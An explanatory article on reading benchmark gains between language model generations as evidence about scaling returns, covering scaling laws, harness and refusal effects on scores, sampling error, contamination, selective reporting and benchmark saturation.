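# How benchmark gains between language model generations are read as evidence about the returns to scaling

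## What is a return to scaling?

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Since about 2020, developers have improved them in large part by scaling, which means training bigger models on more text with more computation. The return to scaling is how much a model improves when that computation is multiplied by a given factor, other things held equal. Large investments depend on it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the hundreds of billions of dollars that developers have announced for data centres as a bet that computing power will remain important.

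Outsiders cannot observe the return to scaling directly, so they measure how much each new model generation outscores the last on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. A model generation is a model that its developer presents as the successor to an earlier one, as OpenAI presented GPT-5 after GPT-4.

### Training, loss and compute

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

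The usual measure of success at this stage is the pretraining loss, which is the average negative log probability that the model gives to the true next token in text it has not seen. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gives the true token a probability of about 13.5%, which is roughly as uncertain as choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The loss depends on how a model splits text into tokens, as van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues explain in their textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), so it can't be compared directly between models that split text differently. Outsiders rarely see the losses of leading models, although some loss curves appeared in 2026.

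Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common estimate is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. The factor of six arises because each token takes about two operations per parameter for the model's prediction and about four more for calculating how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest runs of 2025 likely passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. That is about three hundred times GPT-3's total.

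Pretraining produces a model that continues text. Post-training, which is everything developers do to the model afterwards, turns it into one that answers questions and carries out tasks. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces outputs and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. In mathematics and programming, a program can check each answer and assign the reward, +1 if it is correct and −1 if it is wrong. Developers use RL to make reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer. This reasoning uses inference compute, the computation done while a model answers.

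"More compute" has therefore become ambiguous. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, separates compute used for pretraining from compute used to run a model, and notes that developers can also run models heavily as part of training. Bengio and colleagues find that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, though more compute for initial training still helps. A return measured for pretraining may not hold for reinforcement learning or for longer reasoning.

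### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

The best-known early measurement of the return is by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens. Provided that they divided the compute well between model size and data, loss followed a power law:

L ∝ 1 / C^0.05

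Here L is the loss and C is the training compute. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a cut of about 11%. Suppose a model starts with a loss of 3.00. A tenfold increase in compute lowers it to 2.67, a drop of 0.33. A second drop of 0.33 requires multiplying the compute by another 13.5, and a third requires multiplying it by about 20 more. Together, the three equal drops require about 2,700 times the original compute.

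Kaplan and colleagues saw no flattening at the upper end of their data. They expected it eventually, because no model can predict natural language perfectly and so the loss can never reach zero.

Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that most of any extra compute should go into a bigger model. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger and only 1.8 times the data. Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and found that size and data should grow in equal proportion, so by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments during training and is usually lowered as a run nears its end. Kaplan and colleagues had used one learning-rate schedule for all their runs. The loss measured partway through such a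 run is higher than the loss of a run planned to end there, so shorter training looked less effective than it was.

To test their conclusion they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used the same compute as an earlier model called Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, and it beat Gopher on nearly every test. They also proposed a formula with two separate sources of loss:

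L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The term with N shrinks as the model grows, and the term with D as the data grow. E is the loss due to the unpredictability of the text itself, which remains however large the model becomes.

The constants in that formula were wrong because the original fitting program had stopped too early. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 data points from one of the published graphs, fitted the formula again and got a floor of 1.82, compared with 1.69 in Hoffmann and colleagues. The practical advice still holds, because the corrected constants imply about 20 training tokens per parameter, which matches the ratio Chinchilla used. The faulty constants implied about 70.

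The table uses the corrected formula to show how the floor affects the return to scaling. It starts from Chinchilla and increases model size and data equally.

| Compute relative to Chinchilla | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 10 | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 100 | 1.886 | 0.069 |

The total loss falls by 2.7% with the first tenfold increase and by 1.8% with the second, so the return appears to be fading. On the same curve, the part of the loss above the floor falls by about a third each time, and by that measure the return appears steady. The second measure depends on the floor, which is estimated rather than observed. The correction from 1.69 to 1.82 raised that estimate by about four-fifths of the loss that remains above the corrected floor at Chinchilla's scale.

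Developers have since departed from the 20-token rule on purpose. The rule minimises loss for a given amount of training compute, but a smaller model is cheaper to run, so a company with many users may choose to train one on more tokens than the rule prescribes. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, which was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter. Such a model has a higher loss than the same training compute could have achieved, so comparing released models by training compute alone will make the return on that compute look poor.

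### What people mean by diminishing returns

In the simplest sense, returns diminish when each extra unit of compute improves a model by less than the unit before. The power law implies this. If a run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs another 9 × 10²⁴ to cut its loss by 11%, the next 11% needs another 9 × 10²⁵. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, points out that halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. From GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, compute rose about 70 times, which under the power law lowers the loss by only 19% each time. The essay calls the laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling". Graphs tend to obscure how poor the scaling is, because they usually put compute on a logarithmic axis, where each step to the right multiplies the compute and the curve appears as a straight line.

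The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen thinks this plain sense is of little use in an argument about whether scaling is failing. In November 2024 the economist Scott Sumner argued, in Econlib's *The Importance of Diminishing Returns*, that language models gain less and less from additional data, much as a student who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks would not learn ten times as much from a hundred more. Branwen replied in the comments that this was true and that the field had always known it, since developers had measured the decline and used it to plan their models. Only a result "worse than extrapolation of the known scaling power laws" would be news, as Branwen puts it in *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*. The same usage explains why Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* says that GPT-3 "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". GPT-3 gained less per unit of compute than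 its predecessors had, but it did not fall below the trend.

Branwen's standard is a good one, but hard to apply. Press reports about disappointing new models had prompted the exchange with Sumner. *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, an article on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarised the reports, in which anonymous employees said that OpenAI's next model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Branwen pointed out that one could not tell from the reports what had gone wrong. The model might have failed to reach its predicted loss, or reached it without doing better on benchmarks, or done better on benchmarks without users noticing any benefit. It might also have had too little extra compute for anyone to expect a large improvement. A tenfold increase in compute should cut the loss by 11%, compared with 19% for the seventyfold increases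 of earlier generations, so a visibly smaller improvement could match the trend exactly.

Whether a new model seems to fall short also depends on which trend it is compared with. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that, on logarithmic axes, the best achievable loss curved slightly as compute grew, whereas a pure power law would give a straight line. A straight line extended from small models will eventually predict losses below any floor, and every real model after that point will seem to fall short, even though the same models may match the predictions of a formula that includes a floor.

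A third group uses "returns" in the financial sense. For an investor, returns diminish when another dollar of spending brings in less practical value than the last, and neither the loss nor a benchmark score measures that value. Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, argues that diminishing returns amount to a rising burden on whoever pays, which only repeated gains in hardware, algorithms and systems can keep manageable. On this view, a scaling law can hold perfectly while scaling becomes unaffordable. Forethought's essay allows that financial returns may instead rise much faster than technical quality, since a slightly more reliable system might take over work that its predecessor could not do at all, so a model could fall short of the power law and still be its developer's best investment.

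### From a score to a forecast

People who read a benchmark gain as evidence about scaling usually reason in four steps, often without stating them. In a hypothetical case, a new model answers 80% of the questions on a test, its predecessor answered 70%, and the developer used ten times as much compute to train the new model.

1. The new model scored ten points higher than the old one.
2. The ten points reflect a difference in ability.
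3. The added compute produced that difference.
4. Further compute will produce further differences of a similar kind.

Pessimists take the same steps when they see a gain of two points and conclude that scaling has stalled.

Each step can fail separately. The ten points may come partly from a change in how the developer ran the test. They may also reflect memory more than ability, if the questions were in the newer model's training data. The last step cannot hold literally, because at ten points per tenfold increase the model would reach 100% after two more increases and 110% after three.

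Chinchilla illustrates the third step. On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. The 7.6-point gain required no additional compute and came mostly from dividing the same compute budget better between model size and training data. If the ten-point gain in the invented case included an improvement of that size, and the effects simply added up, compute would account for only 2.4 of the ten points. The forecast for the next tenfold increase in compute would then drop from 90% to about 82%.

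A controlled experiment avoids this problem by varying compute and keeping the rest of the recipe the same. Kaplan and colleagues came close, since their models shared a training corpus, tokenizer and test set, and most shared a basic design. But they measured loss, and benchmark scores may not follow loss. The comparison of Gopher with Chinchilla is about as clean as comparisons between large models get, but even these two differed slightly in data mixture, tokenizer and training algorithm. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they had only these two comparable runs at large scale.

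Successive commercial models differ in much more than scale. Cai, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *A Latent Variable Framework for Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, studied the scores of hundreds of openly available models on 12 benchmarks and concluded that no single scaling curve describes them adequately. Their statistical model treats a language model's ability as the sum of a part that depends on its size and training data and a part shared by its family, meaning models with a similar design, training procedure and data sources. The shared part represents how efficiently the family turns resources into ability. Comparing a small and a large model from the same family isolates the part that depends on resources, but a model and its successor from a new family can differ in both parts, and one pair of scores cannot separate them.

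Developers can measure the return to scaling much more easily than outsiders can. A company that used 70 times more compute on a new generation can train a model with the new recipe at the old scale, using about 1.4% of the full run's compute, and see how much of the gain remains. Outsiders seldom learn the result because, as van Duijn and colleagues observe, commercial developers' technical reports commonly leave out the data recipe and the model's design.

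## How is the gain from one model generation to the next measured?

The gain is usually calculated as the new model's benchmark score minus the old model's. On one science test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered 96.0% of the questions correctly and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answered 94.6%, a gain of 1.4 percentage points. It is harder to make sure that both models were tested under the same conditions and that the difference is larger than chance would produce.

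### What the benchmarks contain

GPQA Diamond, the science test in that example, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Experts wrote them so that a web search would not turn up the answers. According to CodeSOTA, a website that collects benchmark results, people with a PhD in the relevant field get about 65% right and experts from other fields get 34%. A program marks the test by comparing the model's choice with the answer key.

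The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a competition for strong secondary-school students. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can check it and guessing rarely works, but each paper has only 15 problems. FrontierMath, run by the research organisation Epoch AI, has much harder problems. Mathematicians wrote them for the test, and most are unpublished. Its top level, Tier 4, is close to research mathematics. In both tests, a program checks only the final answer, so a model can get full credit for a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning.

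Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*. Many of the answers are short phrases, so testers usually have another language model check whether a reply matches the reference answer, and that model can make mistakes.

The ARC-AGI tests, from the ARC Prize Foundation, use puzzles that require little prior knowledge. In the first two versions, the solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. People need about 30 seconds for an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the aim and the rules by acting. A model's score depends on how many actions it needs compared with people who completed the same level.

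SWE-bench uses real problems from open-source software. The model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, edits the code, and passes if the project's tests then succeed. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems that people have confirmed to be solvable. SWE-bench Pro has harder problems that require larger changes across several files, and its designers tried to reduce the chance that models had already seen the solutions, according to the agency Digital Applied (2026).

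Models have improved quickly on most of these tests. The winner of the first ARC-AGI competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles with a brute-force search program. GPT-6 Astra now scores 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. In June 2025 the independent testing company Artificial Analysis measured Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the leading model, at 84% on GPQA Diamond and 21% on HLE (*Overview of Google I/O benchmarking results*, 2025). By early 2026 Google had reported 48.4% on HLE for *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, and the best scores without tools have since reached about 60%. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gave GPT-5.5 a score of 0.43%.

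### Recent gains

Most of the recent scores in the table below come from developers. OpenAI's release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives results for both that model and GPT-5.6 Sol. The trade publication R&D World (2026) compiled the SWE-bench scores from Anthropic's system cards, the technical documents that accompany its models. The HLE scores also come from Anthropic and were republished by the software company Vellum. The ARC-AGI-3 scores come from the ARC Prize foundation's own standard test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

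| Benchmark | Older model | Newer model | Gain in points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.6 Sol, 94.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 96.0% | 1.4 | OpenAI |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 83.0% | GPT-6 Astra, 97.6% | 14.6 | OpenAI |
| HLE, without tools | Claude Fable 5, 57.8% | Claude Fable 5.1, 60.9% | 3.1 | Vellum |
| ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 92.5% | GPT-6 Astra, 95.0% | 2.5 | OpenAI |
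| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.8% | GPT-6 Astra, 62.7% | 54.9 | ARC Prize |
| SWE-bench Verified | Mythos Preview, 93.9% | Claude Mythos 5, 95.5% | 1.6 | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | Mythos Preview, 77.8% | Claude Mythos 5, 80.3% | 2.5 | R&D World |

GPT-6 Astra scored 1.4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on one test and 54.9 points higher on another. Much of that difference arises because a model that already scores 95% on a test can gain at most 5 more points.

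Developers are therefore moving to other tests. Google DeepMind's table for its newest model, Gemini 4 Carbon, includes none of the benchmarks described above. Anthropic considers GPQA Diamond saturated and plans to stop reporting it, according to R&D World. For the newest models, the easiest comparison is often an index that averages several tests. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) put GPT-6.2 Astra 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the index with 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. The index's nine component tests no longer include GPQA Diamond.

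### How a tester produces a score

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had solved 95.0% of SWE-bench Verified. To measure this, a tester first writes a prompt containing the description of the fault and some general instructions. The instructions can affect the score. For a different coding test, FrontierCode, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra an extra paragraph telling it to avoid unnecessary test files and follow the project's conventions. OpenAI says it did not tune the wording to the test.

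Next the tester needs a harness, the program that connects the model to the task. The harness passes the prompt to the model, runs the commands the model writes, and returns the results so that the model can continue. It also determines which tools the model has and how much of its earlier work the model can still see.

The tester then chooses a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model may write before it answers. Digital Applied, citing the system card, reports that Anthropic used the maximum setting by default. More effort usually helps, but Franzen (2026) notes in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 did worse on FrontierCode 2.0 at maximum effort than at the level below it.

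Anthropic ran each test five times and averaged the results. On a test with 500 problems, a score of 95.0% means that about 2,375 of 2,500 attempts passed. Other testers count a problem as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, which produces higher scores. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing compiled software, GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four.

Changing the harness alone can change a score as much as a new model generation does. R&D World reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, rose from 74.6% to 82.7% when Anthropic switched to another harness. Fable 5 scored 84.3% with the new harness, a gain of 1.6 points over the corrected figure for Opus 4.8 but 9.7 points over the older published one.

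ARC-AGI-3 is a more extreme case. OpenAI was puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on a set of simple games. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders traced much of the problem to the harness. It discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from only its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. When OpenAI built a version that kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of deleting it, the same model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

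ARC Prize later tested GPT-6 Astra with the standard harness and with one that used OpenAI's memory features. Depending on reasoning effort, the model scored between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness and between 96.7% and 99.9% with the memory features, so effort mattered far more with the standard harness.

OpenAI's release page compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% and noted in a footnote that Astra was run on OpenAI's harness. News coverage often left out the footnote. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected the outlet's earlier report and gave 62.7% against 7.8% as the proper comparison. The release page's comparison, which mixes harnesses, gives a gain of 92.1 points, of which 37.2 come from changing Astra's harness.

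OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use. ARC Prize keeps a minimal harness so that models from different companies face the same conditions, and now publishes results from both setups. Either setup can measure progress between generations if both models use it. But a minimal harness may understate the ability of a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning, and a developer's harness includes engineering unrelated to the model's size.

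### Why independent scores differ from developers' scores

Independent testers often use different harnesses and effort levels from the developer's, and they must also decide how to handle refusals. Anthropic's safeguards make Claude Fable 5 decline some questions on biology and computer security. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI got a score of 93.18% on GPQA Diamond when it sent refused questions to the older Opus 4.8, and 55.56% when it counted refusals as failures. The first score combines the answers of two models and the second mostly reflects the safeguards, so neither is a clean measure of what Fable 5 knows.

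Refusals may also explain a smaller disagreement. Anthropic reports a score of 57.8% for Fable 5 on HLE without tools, while Artificial Analysis measured 53% and found that the model refused 9% of the questions. If those refusals counted as wrong answers, the model got about 58% of the remaining questions right, almost the same as Anthropic's figure.

A single comparison can also mix results from different testers or effort settings. Google (2026) calculated Gemini 3 Deep Think's HLE score itself but took the earlier Gemini 3 Pro's score from an outside leaderboard, according to its method notes. Anthropic took its competitors' scores from those companies' own publications. In the FrontierCode 2.0 comparison that Franzen describes, Fable 5.2 ran at its second-highest effort and Gemini 4 Carbon at medium. Such choices usually favour the new model, because its developer has much more reason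 to find the best settings for it than for the model it is being compared with.

### How much of a gain can be chance

Even with identical settings, a benchmark contains only some of the questions that its designers could have written. A different selection would have produced a slightly different score. If a model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error, which is the typical size of this random variation, is

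SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A score of 85% on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 198), or about 2.5 points. The 95% confidence interval extends about twice that far in each direction, from roughly 80% to 90%.

Suppose that one model scores 85% on a test of 200 questions and the next model scores 88%. The standard errors of the two scores are 2.5 and 2.3 points, so the standard error of the difference is √(2.5² + 2.3²), or 3.4 points, which is larger than the 3-point gain. If two equally able models each took a separate test of this size, their scores would differ by 3 points or more about 38% of the time. The test would need more than 1,000 questions for a 3-point gain to be twice its standard error.

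By this calculation, the standard error is 2.1 points for the 1.4-point gain on GPQA Diamond in the table and 1.4 points for the 1.6-point gain on SWE-bench Verified, so either gain could be chance. The 3.1-point gain on HLE is more convincing, because with 2,500 questions the standard error is only 1.4 points. Running each of 500 problems five times averages out luck in the model's individual attempts, but it is less informative than running 2,500 different problems, because the selection of problems stays the same.

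Both models normally answer the same questions, however, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. Comparing them question by question removes this shared difficulty. Suppose that the results on the 198 questions were as follows:

| | Old model right | Old model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| New model right | 164 | 10 |
| New model wrong | 4 | 20 |

The old model has 168 correct answers and the new one 174, again a gain of 3 points. But 184 of the questions don't help show which model is better, since both got them right or both got them wrong. Of the other 14, only the new model got ten right and only the old model got four right. The standard error of the gain is then √(10 + 4 − 6²/198) / 198, or 1.9 points instead of 3.4. The gain is still not conclusive. If each of the 14 questions were equally likely to favour either model, a split of ten to four or wider, in either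 direction, would occur about 18% of the time. If the new model had gained six questions and lost none, the figure would be 3%.

Release tables give only totals, so outsiders can seldom do this calculation, though they can sometimes narrow down the result. OpenAI's FrontierMath Tier 4 scores for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 are 97.6%, 87.8% and 73.2%, which match 40, 36 and 30 correct answers out of 41. If the test did have 41 scored problems, Astra's gain of 14.6 points over GPT-5.6 Sol represents six more correct answers. The gain is probably not due to chance, but treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% range of roughly 2 to 27 points. An estimate of the return to scaling based on this gain would be just as uncertain.

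### Contamination

Sampling error is as likely to shrink a gain as to enlarge it, but contamination, where test questions or their solutions were in a model's training data, is more likely to enlarge it. This is because a newer model usually has more recent training data, and copies and discussions of a test accumulate the longer it has been public. SWE-bench is especially prone to contamination because the original fixes for its problems are on public websites.

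One way to check for contamination is to repeat a test with questions too new for the model to have seen. OpenAI did this for ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. It was concerned that the models had seen the old flaws in training, so it built a second version using flaws from June to August 2026.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
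|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100.0% | 21.5 |
| Version with recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% | 33.5 |

Both models did far worse on the recent flaws. Some of that drop may be because the models were less familiar with them, but the new tasks may also be harder, and OpenAI's results don't separate the two. The gain between the models was larger on the recent flaws than on the original test, partly because Astra could not score above 100% on the original. For this pair, contamination doesn't explain the improvement, although the evidence comes from an internal test by OpenAI, which sells both models.

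The SWE-bench results also suggest that memorised solutions did not produce most of the gain. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by 6.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 10.8 on SWE-bench Pro, which has less leakage. If memorisation were the main cause, one would expect the larger gain on Verified, although scores on Verified were again close to the maximum, which left less room for improvement.

### Training for the test

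A developer can raise a model's benchmark score by training it on similar tasks, even without using any test questions. Epoch AI warns that this leads to overestimates of some models' abilities, and sees some evidence that developers of openly downloadable models do it more aggressively. This usually inflates the gain between generations, because developers can only train for a benchmark once it exists, and the older model may have come out before the benchmark became popular.

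Training on tasks that resemble a benchmark's is hard to distinguish from useful specialisation. OpenAI says that it gave GPT-6 Astra targeted training for professional work. The model scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of business tasks, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On the broader Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, in the version that OpenAI's release page used, the two models were almost level, at 61.2 and 60.9. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained on anything resembling AutomationBench's tasks. But a reader who took the AutomationBench result as a measure of general progress would conclude that the new model was more than twice as good, even though the index showed almost no progress.

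Vellum points out that OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. This access makes OpenAI's gains on the test harder to interpret than those of a company without it, though it is not evidence of misuse.

### Selective reporting

Developers also choose which results to publish. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it reported 20 benchmarks, and the model came first on 19. A year later, one of Anthropic's two new models led on 13 of the 15 lines in its own comparison, by Franzen's count. Tables like these can result from good models or from selective reporting. Suppose a developer tests an old and a new model of equal ability on 40 benchmarks, and the difference on each has a standard error of 3.4 points. If it publishes only the 15 results most favourable to the new model, the average published gain will be about 3.4 points, due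 entirely to chance.

Independent testers reduce this problem by deciding in advance what to measure. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026), OpenAI announced GPT-6.2 Astra by highlighting gains over GPT-6 Astra of 5.2 points on a test of professional work and 9 points on a test of scientific work. Artificial Analysis confirmed that the model was strong in science but found no improvement on its index for coding agents. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than its predecessor on that index, mainly because it lost 14 points on a test of answering questions about code, where it more often left out key facts.

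Researchers who compare generations in hindsight also have to choose which benchmarks to include. When Epoch AI compared GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-5, it favoured well-known benchmarks on which the earlier model in each pair had struggled. This is a sensible way to find tests with room for improvement, but it raises the average gain by leaving out tests on which the earlier model already did well.

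## How are gains compared once a benchmark is nearly solved?

Some well-known benchmarks, such as GPQA Diamond, are now saturated, meaning the leading models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish them. A small gain on a saturated test is therefore weak evidence that the return to scaling has fallen. To keep comparing generations, researchers can convert scores to a unit with no maximum or combine many tests into a single ability scale. Both methods rest on assumptions that can make a falling return look steady, or a steady return look as if it is rising sharply.

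### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text benchmarks and 14 of their properties, such as age, size and whether the questions were public. For each benchmark they compared the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the gap that chance could produce:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is near 1 when the difference is small compared with SE, and near 0 when it is much larger. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation, and 14 of those reached 0.9.

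That count depends on how one estimates the noise. Some benchmarks have a few dozen questions and others hundreds of thousands, so Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions to keep the largest tests from dominating. Suppose the top five models on a test of 198 questions score between 93% and 96%. With the square root, the standard error of the gap is 8.6 points and the index is 0.89. With the full number of questions, the standard error is 2.3 points and the index is 0.18, which counts as low. When Akhtar and colleagues switched to the full number for all 60 benchmarks, the ranking stayed much the same, but only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band out of five. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the figure of nearly half.

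The index also cannot distinguish saturation from what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation, in which the best models have similar scores that are well below the ceiling. Stagnation can end when developers find a better kind of model, as happened with reasoning models on some tests.

Akhtar and colleagues found that 55% of benchmarks more than five years old were saturated, compared with 43% of those less than two years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when they analysed all the properties together. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

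Tests written by experts resisted saturation better than other tests of similar age. ARC-AGI was one of these tests, but GPT-6 Astra has since nearly solved its first version, so expert design seems to delay saturation more than prevent it. Tests with open-ended answers lasted no longer than multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests looked more durable, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

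### Points, errors and odds

A rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 5 points, but it also halves the errors, from 10% to 5%. The odds, meaning the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, rise from 9 to 19. Statisticians often take the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, because it has no upper limit. Here it rises from 2.20 to 2.94, or by about 0.75. A rise from 50% to 55% is also a gain of 5 points, but it removes only a tenth of the errors and adds 0.20 to the log-odds.

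The choice of unit can decide whether returns appear to be falling. Suppose that a developer trains four generations, each with ten times the compute of the one before, and gets these results:

| Generation | Score | Gain in points | Share of errors removed | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | | | |
| Second | 73% | 23 | 46% | 1.0 |
| Third | 88% | 15 | 56% | 1.0 |
| Fourth | 95% | 7 | 60% | 1.0 |

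The return on each tenfold increase is falling fast when measured in points, rising when measured by the share of errors removed, and constant when measured in log-odds. All three measures are valid. A company that pays people to correct a model's errors has good reason to count errors, while someone who wants to know how many more questions the model can answer will prefer points.

Error rates and log-odds magnify whatever happens near the ceiling, a problem that percentage points largely avoid. Many benchmarks contain faulty questions. If 3% of the answers in the key are wrong, a perfect model will score about 97%, and a rise from 90% to 95% removes five-sevenths of the errors that a better model could avoid. Measured against this lower ceiling, the gain in log-odds is 1.3 instead of 0.75. A few faulty questions can therefore change the estimated return by more than half.

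### One scale for many benchmarks

Changing the unit doesn't help when the old and new models took different tests, which is common because developers drop saturated benchmarks and adopt harder ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, proposed a way to connect the tests. They assume that each model has one number for its capability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The expected score of model m on benchmark b is

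score = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A steep slope means that the questions are of similar difficulty, so models pass from failing most of them to solving most of them over a narrow range of capability.

The formula comes from item response theory, a method for analysing exams. Examiners use it to estimate each person's ability and each question's difficulty together, from the pattern of right and wrong answers, so they can compare people who answered different questions. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark as one question, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. One drawback is that a test's weight depends on how its designers divide it into benchmarks. If someone split a test into two similar halves and entered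 both, it would count twice.

Two models that took different tests can be compared through a third model that took both. For example, an older model scores 73% on an easy test, a newer model scores 73% on a hard one, and a third model scores 95% on the easy test and 27% on the hard one. If both slopes are 1, the third model's capability is 3 units above the easy test's difficulty and 1 unit below the hard test's, so the hard test is 4 units more difficult. The older and newer models are each 1 unit above the difficulty of the test they took, so the newer model is 4 units more capable.

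Nobody knows the slopes in advance, so the method needs many models scored on several benchmarks each. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with three scores or fewer. A program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them all together to minimise the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. The newest benchmarks are hard to place because nearly all models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think the method probably overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks.

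The scores cannot determine the scale's zero or unit, because the predictions stay the same if we add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if we double them all and halve the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, the first GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the regularly updated version of this scale. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Since the zero is arbitrary, this does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, just as 30°C is not 50% hotter than 20°C.

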